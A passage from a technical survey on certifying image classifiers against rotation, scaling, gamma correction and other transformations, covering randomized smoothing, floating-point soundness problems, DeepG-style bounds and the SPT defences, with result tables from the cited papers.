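Gamma correction keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so it never causes clipping, but saving the result in an 8-bit file rounds every value to one of 256 levels. With an exponent of 2, original 8-bit values from 0 to 11 become 0. The value 12 becomes 1, and reversing the correction turns that 1 into 16.

Muravev and Petiushko call certification without this rounding "idealized" and certification with it "realistic". For the realistic setting, they measured how far two rounded corrections in a row differ from a single one with the combined power. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean length of this difference stayed below 0.18 for 90% of the pictures when the attacker's power was between 0.86 and 1.15, and below 0.22 when it was between 0.71 and 1.33. Either bound is about one brightness step per value when spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values.

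To cover an error of this size, they smooth twice. The defender draws a random power, applies it, and then classifies many noisy copies of the result, so that the label cannot change within the error bound. The vote over powers uses these more stable labels. With 40 powers and 50 noisy copies of each, one picture takes 2,000 runs of the network. The results on CIFAR-10 are much lower than in the idealized setting:

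| Setting | Powers covered | Random powers | Noisy copies of each | Allowed error probability | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized | 0.154 to 2.44 | 1,000 | none | 0.1% | 81% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 | 50 | 0.1% | 13% |
| Realistic | 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 | 50 | 1% | 20% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 20 | 50 | 0.1% | 18% |
| Realistic | 0.86 to 1.15 | 40 | 50 | 1% | 33% |

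The drop has other causes besides rounding. The base classifier also has to tolerate noise, which makes it less accurate, and the number of random powers falls from 1,000 to 40 or fewer. The method also subtracts about 0.11 from the winning class's share of the vote, mostly because the error bound fails for one picture in ten. After this deduction, even 40 unanimous votes certify only powers from about 0.67 to 1.37, which barely covers the range from 0.71 to 1.33. More computation and a more reliable error bound would probably raise these figures, but the table doesn't show by how much.

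### Floating-point arithmetic

On a computer, subtracting additive noise δ only approximately undoes adding it, because programs usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits, and round after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, the result is 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more significant digit than the format can hold, and rounding removes the 1.

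*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding errors can produce a false certificate. Its base classifier takes a single pixel value v and returns class 1 if (v − a) + a equals v exactly, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic this is always true. In floating-point arithmetic it is true for practically every noisy copy of a, since each copy is itself the result of adding something to a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing therefore certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a, although it assigns class 0 to the value 0, which is only 0.82 away.

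The same trick works better on whole pictures. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified radius of 3.8 around a chosen CIFAR-10 picture. Raising 512 of the picture's 3,072 values by one brightness step each, a distance of less than 0.09, changed the label. The smoothing proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily, but rounding leaves traces of the original number in the last digits of each noisy value. If each value in a noisy copy of one picture has a 99% chance of also being possible for the other picture, the chance that 1,536 values are all possible is about 2 in 10 million.

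These classifiers are contrived, but a company could use one to obtain impressive certificates on a test set it knows in advance. Voráček and Hein fix this by deliberately rounding each noisy value to a whole brightness step. They draw the rounded values directly from the correct probabilities instead of adding noise and rounding afterwards. Sums of whole numbers are exact, so the proof holds again. In the example with a single pixel value, the certified radius drops to 0.6, so the certified range no longer includes 0.

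For ordinary networks, the repair barely changes certified accuracy. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 fell from 60.2% to 60.0%. When the defender reused the same noise for all pictures, certification time rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per picture. With fresh noise for every picture, it rose to 32 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 9 to 129 seconds on ImageNet.

Certificates that do not use random noise have similar problems. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. They searched the floating-point numbers next to the certified radius and found violations for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers. This figure counts attacks whose length, as computed in floating point, was within the radius. When the true length had to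 be within it, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix this, because the error grows with the size of the input and the number of operations. They instead propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounds the bounds outwards.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much floating-point rounding affects robustness certificates for ordinary networks. The certificates use a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. A formally verified program computed the certificates in exact arithmetic, but the networks ran in single precision. Murray found false certificates only at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around ordinary test images found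 none at the radii used in practice.

The result was different when an attacker could choose the network's weights. Murray added a constant of several million to every neuron in a late layer and cancelled it in the next one (one million was enough for handwritten digits). In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but rounding such large numbers can erase the small differences that decide the label. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but at least 7.9% of its certificates at the standard radius were false. Murray's own certifier, which adds a bound on the rounding error across the whole certified region, rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took only milliseconds per input.

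A proof can also fail because it assumes a property that the program lacks. The activation function *SoftSign* never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in single precision. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision in which a particular machine computes sums. Every verifier they tested missed this because it checked the mathematical network rather than the program running on the machine.

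For a defender who trusts the network's supplier, floating-point errors matter much less than errors from storing the picture. Murray found false certificates at radii around 100,000 times smaller than the error from saving a gamma-corrected picture in 8 bits. But a defender who receives the network from someone with a reason to cheat needs one of the repairs.

### Transformations that stay exact

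Flips, quarter turns of a square image and wrap-around shifts by whole pixels only move pixel values to new places. Their inverses restore the original image bit for bit, because these transformations compute no new values that would need rounding or clipping and move no pixels out of the frame.

Because there are finitely many such changes, a defender may not need random samples. Suppose an attacker can rotate a picture by any multiple of 90 degrees. The defender classifies all four rotations of the received picture and returns the majority label, with a fixed rule for ties. The original has the same four rotations, so it gets the same label. The backward guarantee therefore holds with certainty, and the defender runs the network four times.

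Rotation by arbitrary angles can also be exact if the data have no grid. A *point cloud* represents an object as a list of points in space, each with three coordinates, and is the usual output of a laser scanner. Rotating it only requires computing new coordinates for each point, without interpolation, so rotating the cloud back restores it up to floating-point error.

In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) used smoothing to certify classifiers for point clouds. When rotations about a fixed axis are combined, their angles add, so the radius formula for brightness and ideal translation applies unchanged. On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories, certified accuracy was 84.2% for angles up to 20 degrees and 81.3% for angles up to 180 degrees. As with ideal shifts, a certificate for a received cloud over the same range of angles also covers the original cloud.

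A certificate can be hard to obtain even when a transformation has an exact inverse. Two rotations about arbitrary axes combine into a single rotation, but their parameters do not add. Chu and colleagues therefore certified many sample rotations and used added noise to cover the gaps between them. Certified accuracy was 69.2% for angles up to 10 degrees and 55.5% for angles up to 15 degrees.

A family of transformations can also fail to be reversible when there is no grid. *Tapering* stretches an object sideways by a factor of 1 + θz, where z is the height of the point. With θ = 0.5, a point at height 1 moves to 1.5 times its original distance from the axis. Tapering again with θ = −0.5 multiplies that distance by 0.5, which leaves the point at 0.75 times its original distance. A defender who knows θ can divide by 1.5 to restore this point, but no single taper restores the points at every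 height.

Exact inverses also allow a defender to extend certificates against other changes. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, consider networks whose output stays the same when a point cloud is rotated or moved as a whole, or its points are reordered. As with images and quarter turns, this invariance enlarges the region that noise smoothing certifies. Suppose an attacker moves all 64 points of a cloud by 0.1 in the same direction. The total Euclidean distance is 0.8, which may exceed the certified radius. But if the network ignores the cloud's position, only each point's movement relative to the average movement counts, and here that is zero.

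## Guarantees for rotation and scaling when the original image is known

The smoothing proof for rotation fails on a pixel grid because the random copies of a received photo have been interpolated twice. A defender who has the original x can avoid the second interpolation by making every rotated picture directly from x. A proof then doesn't require two rotations to combine into one, or any rotation to have an inverse. But the defender can test only finitely many angles between −30° and 30°, so the proof also has to cover the untested angles.

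### From sampled angles to a whole range

Li and colleagues fill the gaps with pixel noise. The defender picks N evenly spaced angles a₁ to a_N that span the allowed set A and rotates x by each of them. They then run ordinary pixel-noise smoothing on each of the N pictures. All of them must get the same label as x, and each gets a radius within which additive noise cannot change that label. Finally, the defender works out how far a picture turned by some other allowed angle can lie from the nearest of the N pictures:

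M = max over a in A of minᵢ ‖T(x, a) − T(x, aᵢ)‖.

The label is the same for every angle in A if M is below the smallest of the N radii,

M < R = (σ/2) minᵢ (Φ⁻¹(p_A,i) − Φ⁻¹(p_B,i)),

where p_A,i and p_B,i are the vote shares at the picture turned by aᵢ.

This holds because, for any allowed angle a, the picture T(x, a) equals the nearest sampled picture plus a difference no longer than M. The sampled picture's noise certificate covers every difference shorter than R, including this one. Rotation only determines which images must be covered, and the guarantee itself comes from the certificate for additive noise. Li and colleagues call transformations that can be handled this way *differentially resolvable*, a class that includes practically every transformation whose pixel values change continuously with its parameter.

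The smoothed classifier in this method adds pixel noise to its input but does not rotate it. Li and colleagues also call M the maximum interpolation error, but M compares images each produced by a single rotation of x, so it does not measure the difference between rotating twice and rotating once.

Testing many angles does not raise the risk of a false certificate, as long as the number of noisy copies per angle is fixed. If the label changes somewhere in A, at least one sampled picture must have a true radius of M or less. That picture passes its test with a probability of at most 0.1%, and a certificate requires every sampled picture to pass.

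### Two levels of sampling

The defender cannot measure M at every angle either, so they need an upper bound on it. Dᵢ(a) is the squared distance between T(x, a) and T(x, aᵢ). The defender picks n angles, c₁ to c_n, between each pair of neighbouring angles aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁, rotates x by each, and measures the distance from each rotated image to T(x, aᵢ) and T(x, aᵢ₊₁).

A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast Dᵢ can change per radian, covers what happens between two finer angles. If they are h apart, Dᵢ can rise above the average of its two end values by at most Lh/2. Li and colleagues add Lh, a safe overestimate, which gives

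Mᵢ = ½ maxⱼ min{Dᵢ(cⱼ) + Dᵢ(cⱼ₊₁), Dᵢ₊₁(cⱼ) + Dᵢ₊₁(cⱼ₊₁)} + Lh.

The square root of the largest Mᵢ is an upper bound on M.

For rotation, L is the sum of 2 · d · m_Δ · m over all pixels and colour channels, where d is the pixel's distance from the centre. Rotating the image by a small angle moves the point that supplies the pixel's value by d times that angle. m_Δ is the largest difference between neighbouring values along that path, and m is the largest value on it. Sharp edges and pixels far from the centre therefore make the bound worse.

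For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues mention N = 556 and n = 200. Suppose the range is ±10° and each of the roughly 2,400 values inside the picture's central circle lies 10 pixels from the centre, in an area where brightness changes by 0.1 per pixel and reaches 0.5. The true M is then about 0.015, but the formula gives a bound of 0.088, mostly because of the term Lh. With this bound and σ = 0.05, the top class needs 96% of the noisy votes at every sampled angle. Raising n to 2,000 lowers the bound to 0.03 and the required share to 74%.

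The finer angles take little compute because they require only rotations and no runs of the network. Smoothing at 556 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each already takes up to 5.6 million runs, and smoothing at all the finer angles too would take more than a billion. Li and colleagues also draw the noisy copies in batches, move on to the next angle as soon as the radius is large enough, and stop at the first angle that fails. The bound on M does not depend on the network, so a laboratory can compute it once for a test set and reuse it for every model.

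Borders need separate treatment because pixels can jump in value as they enter or leave the frame. For rotation, the method prevents these jumps by blacking out everything outside the central circle. For scaling with black padding, the jumps occur at no more than H + W scaling factors for an image of H by W pixels. The method lists these factors and bounds the distance separately on either side of each one.

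### Where the method uses the original

Without using the received photo, the defender rotates x to make the N pictures, measures distances between rotated copies of x, and calculates L from the pixel values of x.

The same program, run on x′, would certify only further rotations of x′. Because of interpolation, these rotations generally do not include the original image, even if one of them turns x′ back by exactly the right angle.

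The noise radius could in principle cover the difference between the turned-back picture and x, but the radius is small. With σ = 0.05 and 10,000 noisy copies, the largest radius the method can certify is 0.16. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about three quarters of a brightness step per value. On ImageNet, where Li and colleagues use σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.6, or about one step per value. Turning a detailed photo and then turning it back usually changes it by more. The defender would also have to bound this change without having seen x. Li and colleagues point out that certifying a transformed input is a different goal from theirs, and they do not compare their results with methods designed for it.

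The forward guarantee also assumes that the attacker rotates the picture exactly as the defender's software does. Li and colleagues relax this by allowing an additional perturbation of length r and a brightness shift of up to b₀. The defender then randomizes the brightness too, with standard deviation σ_b, and the condition becomes

√((M + r)² + (σb₀/σ_b)²) < R.

The experiments use r = 0.05. Saving a rotated ImageNet picture with 8 bits per value typically moves it by about 0.4, so this setting does not cover an ordinary image file. An r large enough to cover one would use up a quarter of the largest certifiable radius.

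### Bounding pixel values instead of adding noise

A defender who knows the network's weights can obtain a certificate without random noise. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a program that computes such certificates for rotation, scaling and combinations of such changes.

As the angle changes, the value of each pixel in the rotated picture follows a curve. DeepG encloses each curve over the range of angles between two straight lines. It fits the lines to the pixel's values at sampled angles, uses optimization to bound how far the curve can go outside them between samples, and then moves the lines outwards by that bound.

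Lines are better than fixed limits because they tie all pixels to the same angle. Suppose one pixel darkens from 0.8 to 0.4 over two degrees while another brightens from 0.4 to 0.8. Fixed limits would let each pixel take any value from 0.4 to 0.8, so they would allow pictures in which both are dark, which no rotation produces. The lines exclude most such pictures, so the verifier has fewer impossible cases to handle.

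DeepG then passes the region to a verifier called DeepPoly, which carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. This is easy for layers that only add and multiply by fixed weights, but harder for neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. If a neuron's input is provably always positive or always negative, its output is a linear function of its input. Otherwise the verifier has to enclose the output between two lines, which makes the bounds somewhat looser. If the score of the predicted class exceeds every other score throughout the region, the label is guaranteed for all angles in the range.

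Like the sampling method, DeepG starts from a given picture and covers single transformations of it. That picture may already have been altered. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that the network still misclassifies an adversarial picture under every geometric change within a range.

### Rotation and scaling results from 2021

Li and colleagues compared their method with DeepG and DistSPT. DistSPT is the version of Fischer and colleagues' smoothing over angles that certifies test sets whose original images are known. The table shows certified accuracy, and all its figures are forward guarantees.

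| Transformation | Dataset | Allowed range | Sampled angles or factors with pixel noise | DeepG | DistSPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% | 85.8% for ±30° | 82% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 37% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 22% |
| | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | too slow | 16%, random attacks only |
| Scaling | MNIST | ±30% | 97.2% | 85.0% | not tested |
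| | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | not tested |
| | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% | too slow | not tested |

DeepG does reasonably well for rotations of ±10° but almost fails for ±30°, where the curves bend more and straight lines fit them poorly. Lines still work much better than fixed limits for each pixel. For ±10°, DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while a program that used only fixed limits certified 20.2%.

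The comparison reflects differences in networks and computing time as well as proof methods. Li and colleagues trained networks for their own method, used the networks that came with DeepG, and set DeepG to spend about 1,000 seconds per picture. DeepG's certificates hold with certainty, at least in exact arithmetic, whereas a smoothing certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, DistSPT estimated its error bound from samples, so its 16% applies only to an attacker who tries ten random angles.

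On ImageNet, the noise lowers ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 46.2% for the classifier that withstands rotation. Under the strongest rotation attack, an ordinary network still classified 37.0% of the pictures correctly, almost the same as the smoothed classifier's 37.8%. Under scaling attacks, the ordinary network did better, with 49.8% against 36.4%. A defender concerned only with scaling would therefore gain a proof of robustness but lose accuracy, even under attack. But when the attacker could change scale and brightness by up to 30% each, the smoothed classifier kept 36.0% accuracy and the ordinary network only 8.8%.

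The noise level has to balance two needs, as the results for rotation by up to 30 degrees on ImageNet show:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

The noise must be large enough for the radii to cover the gaps between sampled angles, but small enough that the network doesn't make too many mistakes.

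Certifying one ImageNet picture took an average of 39 minutes for rotation and 20 minutes for scaling. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 30 degrees took an average of 141 seconds. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 30 degrees still had a certified accuracy of 48.2% for 50 degrees and 37.4% for 60.

### From flat rotation to a moving camera

Deterministic methods have since become more precise and faster. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced DeepG's straight lines with lines made of several straight segments, which follow the pixel curves more closely. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended this method to camera movement in three dimensions.

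A *homography* describes how the picture of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, changes when the camera moves. Unlike a flat rotation, it includes perspective, so parts of the surface that are farther away look smaller. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the column u of a pixel in the new picture takes its content from the column u₀ of the old one, where

u₀ = x_c + f tan(θ + ψ) and tan θ = (u − x_c)/f.

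Here f is the focal length in pixels, x_c is the middle column, and θ is the pixel's angle from the camera's axis. Durand and colleagues write the same relation as a quotient of sines and cosines. The formula fails when θ + ψ reaches 90°, which did not happen in the ranges they studied. It holds for any scene when the camera turns sideways, but when the camera changes position, the scene must be flat and nothing may block the view.

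The proof starts from the original picture. The method divides the range of camera positions into pieces, samples each pixel's value in every piece, and fits the line that stays below the samples with the smallest average gap. The pixel's value may still dip below this line between samples. A Lipschitz bound limits this dip, and the method keeps halving the intervals until the limit is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. It then lowers the line by that amount and builds an upper line in the same way. The verifier VENUS checks the network's label over the resulting region.

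For in-plane rotations of up to 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues bound one CIFAR-10 image in 99 seconds on a laptop, compared with 910 seconds for their own version of the earlier program. At 20 degrees, the time fell from 891 to 531 seconds and the bounds were about 7% tighter. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA also improve the fitted lines and the Lipschitz step. They run the computation on graphics processors and report greater precision and speed than earlier work.

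Robustness is harder to certify when a camera turns sideways or tilts up or down than when it rolls, which only rotates the picture. Durand and colleagues used networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verification programs, and 100 pictures from each dataset. For rolls of up to 5 degrees, they certified 61% of the MNIST digits and 69% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. For sideways turns (yaw) of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% and 7%, and for upward or downward tilts, 5% and 10%. They certified none of the traffic signs, although 178 of those checks ran out of time.

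The share of certified MNIST digits falls quickly as the yaw range grows:

| Largest yaw angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to land or go around. They certified only 16% of the test images for camera translations of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. An approaching aircraft moves far more than that, so these certificates would be little use in flight. The developers had not trained the network for robustness, and better training might raise the figures.

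An image without a certificate need not be vulnerable, although Durand and colleagues describe the results as practical vulnerabilities. The pixel bounds still include images that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier may have failed on one of those. Only a camera position that changes the label would prove a weakness. Part of the fall with yaw angle probably has the same cause, since the bounds fit worse over a wider range. Splitting the range into smaller intervals and certifying each would reduce this problem but require more computation.

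The benchmark's rotation ranges also run in only one direction, from 0 to 5 degrees. This is valid when the original image is known, but a received image would need the opposite range, as with one-way brightening.

### A trained network in place of the transformation

The methods so far require a formula for the transformation. Hao and colleagues do without one in GSmooth, which uses the same kind of trained imitation for rotation and scaling as for blur. For a picture x and a parameter θ, the imitation has the form

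T(x, θ) ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter, F₂ encodes the picture, and H produces the transformed picture. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the random parameters and σ₂ that of the noise added to the sum of the codes. If F₁ is linear with slope A₁, the certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M*), with M* = max √(1/σ₁² + ‖J‖²/σ₂²).

J compares the rate at which the transformed picture's code changes, as the attacker's parameter grows, with A₁, the rate at which the parameter's own code changes. If the two rates are equal, J is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary radius for additive parameters. J therefore measures how far the transformation is from composing. With σ₁ = 10°, σ₂ = 0.2 and a J of 0.02 per degree, the radius is 29% smaller than for a rotation that composes perfectly.

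This guarantee also covers only transformations applied to the clean image x. Hao and colleagues define p_A and p_B as vote shares at x, and M* depends on transformed versions of x. The method would certify further transformations of x′ if it were run on x′. The added noise compensates for the fact that the transformations do not compose, but it does not make it possible to recover x from x′.

For rotation and scaling, Hao and colleagues report slightly lower certified accuracy than the method with sampled angles. On CIFAR-10, they reached 65.6% versus 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 54.3% versus 58.8% for scaling by up to 30%. They suggest that the Lipschitz bound designed specifically for rotation explains the difference. Their proof also relies on the true maximum M*, which they search for numerically. If the search missed the maximum, it would overstate the radius.

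A trained imitation has the advantage of covering a wide range of transformations, including irreversible ones such as *pixelation*, which replaces each block of pixels with a single colour. Many different originals produce the same pixelated image, and pixelating it further cannot bring back the lost detail. Hao and colleagues still certified 87.1% of MNIST digits and 45.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures against pixelation, because they started from the originals.

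## Guarantees for a rotated image when the original is unknown

A defender who has only the received photo x′ can rotate it by random angles and take a vote over a classifier's predictions, but the smoothing proof applies to copies of the original rotated only once. The copies of x′ have been rotated twice, so to use the proof, the defender has to bound the difference between the two kinds of copy without seeing the original.

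Fischer and colleagues propose three defences based on smoothing over the parameters of a transformation (SPT). BaseSPT ignores the difference, DistSPT estimates it from other images, and IndivSPT bounds it for every original that could have produced x′.

At NeurIPS 2020, Fischer and colleagues reported that DistSPT was provably accurate on 73% of Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Li and colleagues later pointed out a bug in the program, and the corrected figure is 50%. The results below come from the corrected version of the paper, which replaces all the conference figures for DistSPT and IndivSPT.

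### Two layers of smoothing

Suppose the attacker rotates the original image x by an angle a to produce x′, and the defender rotates x′ by a random angle b. The defender gets the image T(x′, b), but the proof requires the label of T(x, a + b), an image the defender cannot produce without x. Assume for now that the Euclidean distance between these two images is at most E.

The inner layer applies ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to T(x′, b). Its label counts only if the noise certificate has a radius of at least E. T(x, a + b) lies within that radius, so the defender knows that the inner classifier would give it the same label, even though they cannot compute that image without the original x.

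The outer layer repeats this for many random angles b and counts the labels. Each certified label is also the label of x rotated once by a + b, so the count at x′ is a vote over rotated copies of x, with angles centred on a. The rest of the proof is the same as for ideal translations. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's angle, the smoothed classifier gives x and x′ the same label. The defender doesn't need to rotate x′ back or reconstruct x.

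In practice, it is hard to find a useful E that holds for every random angle. Fischer and colleagues therefore let the bound fail for a small share ρ of the angles b. In those cases, a copy that votes for class A may correspond to a once-turned picture with another label. The version of the radius formula for an imperfect stand-in allows for this:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)).

For example, let σ be 30 degrees and suppose all 200 rotated copies get the same label. At the confidence level in the experiments, the lower bound on p_A is 97.3%. The radius is then 57 degrees with ρ = 0.001 and 43 degrees with ρ = 0.05.

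A large E makes certification harder than a large ρ does. On ImageNet, the inner layer uses noise of strength 0.5 and 2,500 noisy versions of each rotated copy. To cover an error of 1.20, about 99.8% of the noisy versions must get the same label. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of 1.34, so Fischer and colleagues had to raise the noise to 0.55 to cover an error of 1.35.

The circular mask and the blur keep E small. In a test on ImageNet, the largest observed error was 0.91 with both steps, 9.25 without the blur, and 70.66 without the mask. The inner layer could not have covered either of the two larger errors.

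### BaseSPT ignores the error

BaseSPT uses only the outer layer, with an ordinary network and 1,000 rotated or shifted copies of each image. Fischer and colleagues tested it against the worst of 100 random angles or shifts for each image. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network under attack | BaseSPT under attack |
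|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 73% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±30° | 26% | 85% |
| GTSRB | Rotation, ±30° | 30% | 88% |
| ImageNet | Rotation, ±30° | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST | Shift, ±4 pixels on each axis | 3% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shift, ±4 pixels on each axis | 10% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shift, ±4 pixels on each axis | 44% | 79% |
| GTSRB | Shift, ±4 pixels on each axis | 30% | 63% |
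| ImageNet | Shift, ±20 pixels on each axis | 65% | 75% |

BaseSPT recovers most of the accuracy lost to rotation and takes between one and eight seconds per image. The test somewhat favors BaseSPT, because the attacker chose the angles that worked best against the ordinary network. An attacker who targeted the vote instead might lower accuracy further.

The formula for R also gives a radius for BaseSPT, but that radius is not a certificate. Fischer and colleagues computed it for 30 pictures from each dataset and then tried random rotations within it. Some rotations changed the label for 14 CIFAR-10 pictures and one ImageNet picture, but none did for MNIST. When they retrained the CIFAR-10 network with the circular mask, 10 of the 30 pictures still had violations. They then gave the classifier copies turned once by the combined angle instead of copies turned twice, and all the violations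 disappeared. This is good evidence that the second interpolation broke the guarantee.

### DistSPT estimates the error from other pictures

The defender has the originals of the images in the training set and can measure the error directly. DistSPT assumes that future originals will come from the same source and have similar errors.

Fischer and colleagues begin with 1,000 pictures. For each random angle b, they need the largest error that any allowed attack angle could cause. They find an upper limit on it with interval arithmetic. Splitting the attack range into smaller pieces makes the bounds tighter. They choose an E slightly above the errors they find, and then test it on 1,000 pictures with 8,000 random angles each. This gives a lower bound on

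q_E = P_x( P_b( max over a of ‖ε(a, b, x)‖ ≤ E ) ≥ 1 − ρ ),

where ε is the interpolation error. In words, q_E is the share of originals for which the error stays below E for nearly all random angles, whatever angle the attacker picks. In these experiments "nearly all" means 99.9%.

When an image arrives, the defender uses the stored value of E and needs no information about the original. DistSPT therefore gives a backward guarantee, but it may fail for a share 1 − q_E of originals. The next table shows certified accuracy on clean test images for rotations up to the stated angle.

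| Dataset | E | q_E | Accuracy of the base classifier | Certified at 0° | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° | Turned copies | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 89% | 88% | 85% | 200 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 31% | 28% | 19% | 50 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 32% | 30% | 25% | 200 | 351 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 (sampled) | 97% | 78% | 74% | 72% | 61% | 50 | 101 |
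| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 (sampled) | 99% | 78% | 64% | 62% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.95 (sampled) | 75% | 38% | 30% | 24% | 12% | 50 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1.20 (sampled) | 97% | 38% | 23% | 19% | 9% | 50 | 101 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 (sampled) | 99% | 38% | 16% | 12% | 6% | 50 | 100 |

The rows marked "sampled" have a weaker guarantee. Because interval arithmetic was too slow for so many large images, Fischer and colleagues replaced the maximum error over all attack angles with the largest error among ten random angles. Formally, these certificates cover only an attacker who picks angles at random, for example by trying ten and keeping the worst. An attacker who searches systematically might find an angle with a larger error. Fischer and colleagues report that the full calculation gives similar values where they tried it, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the bound.

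On CIFAR-10, most of the loss occurs before any rotation. The base classifier classifies 56% of the images correctly, but only 31% are certified even at 0 degrees, because the inner layer has to withstand noise large enough to cover E. The further drop to 19% at 30 degrees is partly due to the small number of rotated copies. With 50 copies, at least 49 must agree for a radius of 30 degrees. With 200 copies, about nine in ten are enough, and the certified share rises to 25%.

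A smaller E gives more certificates but a lower q_E, so the certified share can be misleading, as it is on ImageNet. With E = 0.95, DistSPT certifies 12% of the pictures at 30 degrees, but the error bound may fail for 25% of originals, which could include every certified picture. With E = 1.20, it certifies 9% and the bound may fail for 3%, so at least 6% of the pictures are certified and safe against random attacks. For Restricted ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues reuse the bounds from the full dataset, but a failure rate measured on all of ImageNet may not hold for ten selected classes.

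The attacker cannot break the bound by choosing a particular angle, at least where the calculation covers all angles. But q_E is an average over originals, so the bound may not hold if the attacker can also choose the original and sends pictures full of fine detail, for which the interpolation error is large. The proxy certificate for additive noise has the same weakness.

Fischer and colleagues also ran DistSPT on pictures that an attacker had already rotated, the case backward guarantees are meant for. Out of 100 MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, they certified that 91 had the same label as the unseen original, and that label was correct. With bicubic interpolation, which uses more surrounding pixels than bilinear, they certified 90. On CIFAR-10, however, covering 99% of pictures with bicubic interpolation would require E = 1.10 instead of 0.55, which they consider too large for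 the inner layer.

### A tighter bound that needs the original

A single E for the whole dataset has to allow for pictures with unusually large errors. A variant called DistSPTˣ computes a separate E for each test picture. On MNIST, the average E falls from 0.45 to 0.34 and certified accuracy at 30 degrees rises from 85% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 rotated copies, certified accuracy rises from 19% to 22%. The gain is much larger for shifted MNIST digits, where certified accuracy at a radius of 1.4 pixels rises from 49% to 85%.

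To compute the separate bound, the defender has to rotate the original once, rotate it twice, and compare the two results. They can do this for a test set, but not for a photo that has already been rotated, so the variant has only a forward guarantee.

The variant also takes longer. Bounding the error of one CIFAR-10 image takes 82 seconds, and smoothing takes another 92. For ImageNet, even the sampled bound takes 74 seconds on a server with 128 processor threads, or 766 seconds on the machine used for the other experiments. These delays are easier to accept when certifying a test set in advance than when certifying a stream of incoming photos.

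### IndivSPT computes the possible originals

IndivSPT bounds the error for the specific image received, without relying on a training set. It first computes the inverse set of x′, which is the set of images that could have produced x′. Listing every image in this set is infeasible, so the method stores a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The resulting set includes every image that could have produced x′, but may also include some that could not.

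Fischer and colleagues work through an example for one pixel. They place the centre of the picture at (0, 0) and the pixels at odd coordinates, so neighbouring pixels are two units apart. They use the received pixel at (5, 1) to bound the value p of the original pixel at (3, 3). The published bounds imply that the received pixel's value p′ is about 0.899, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The defender assumes an attack angle θ between 23 and 26 degrees.

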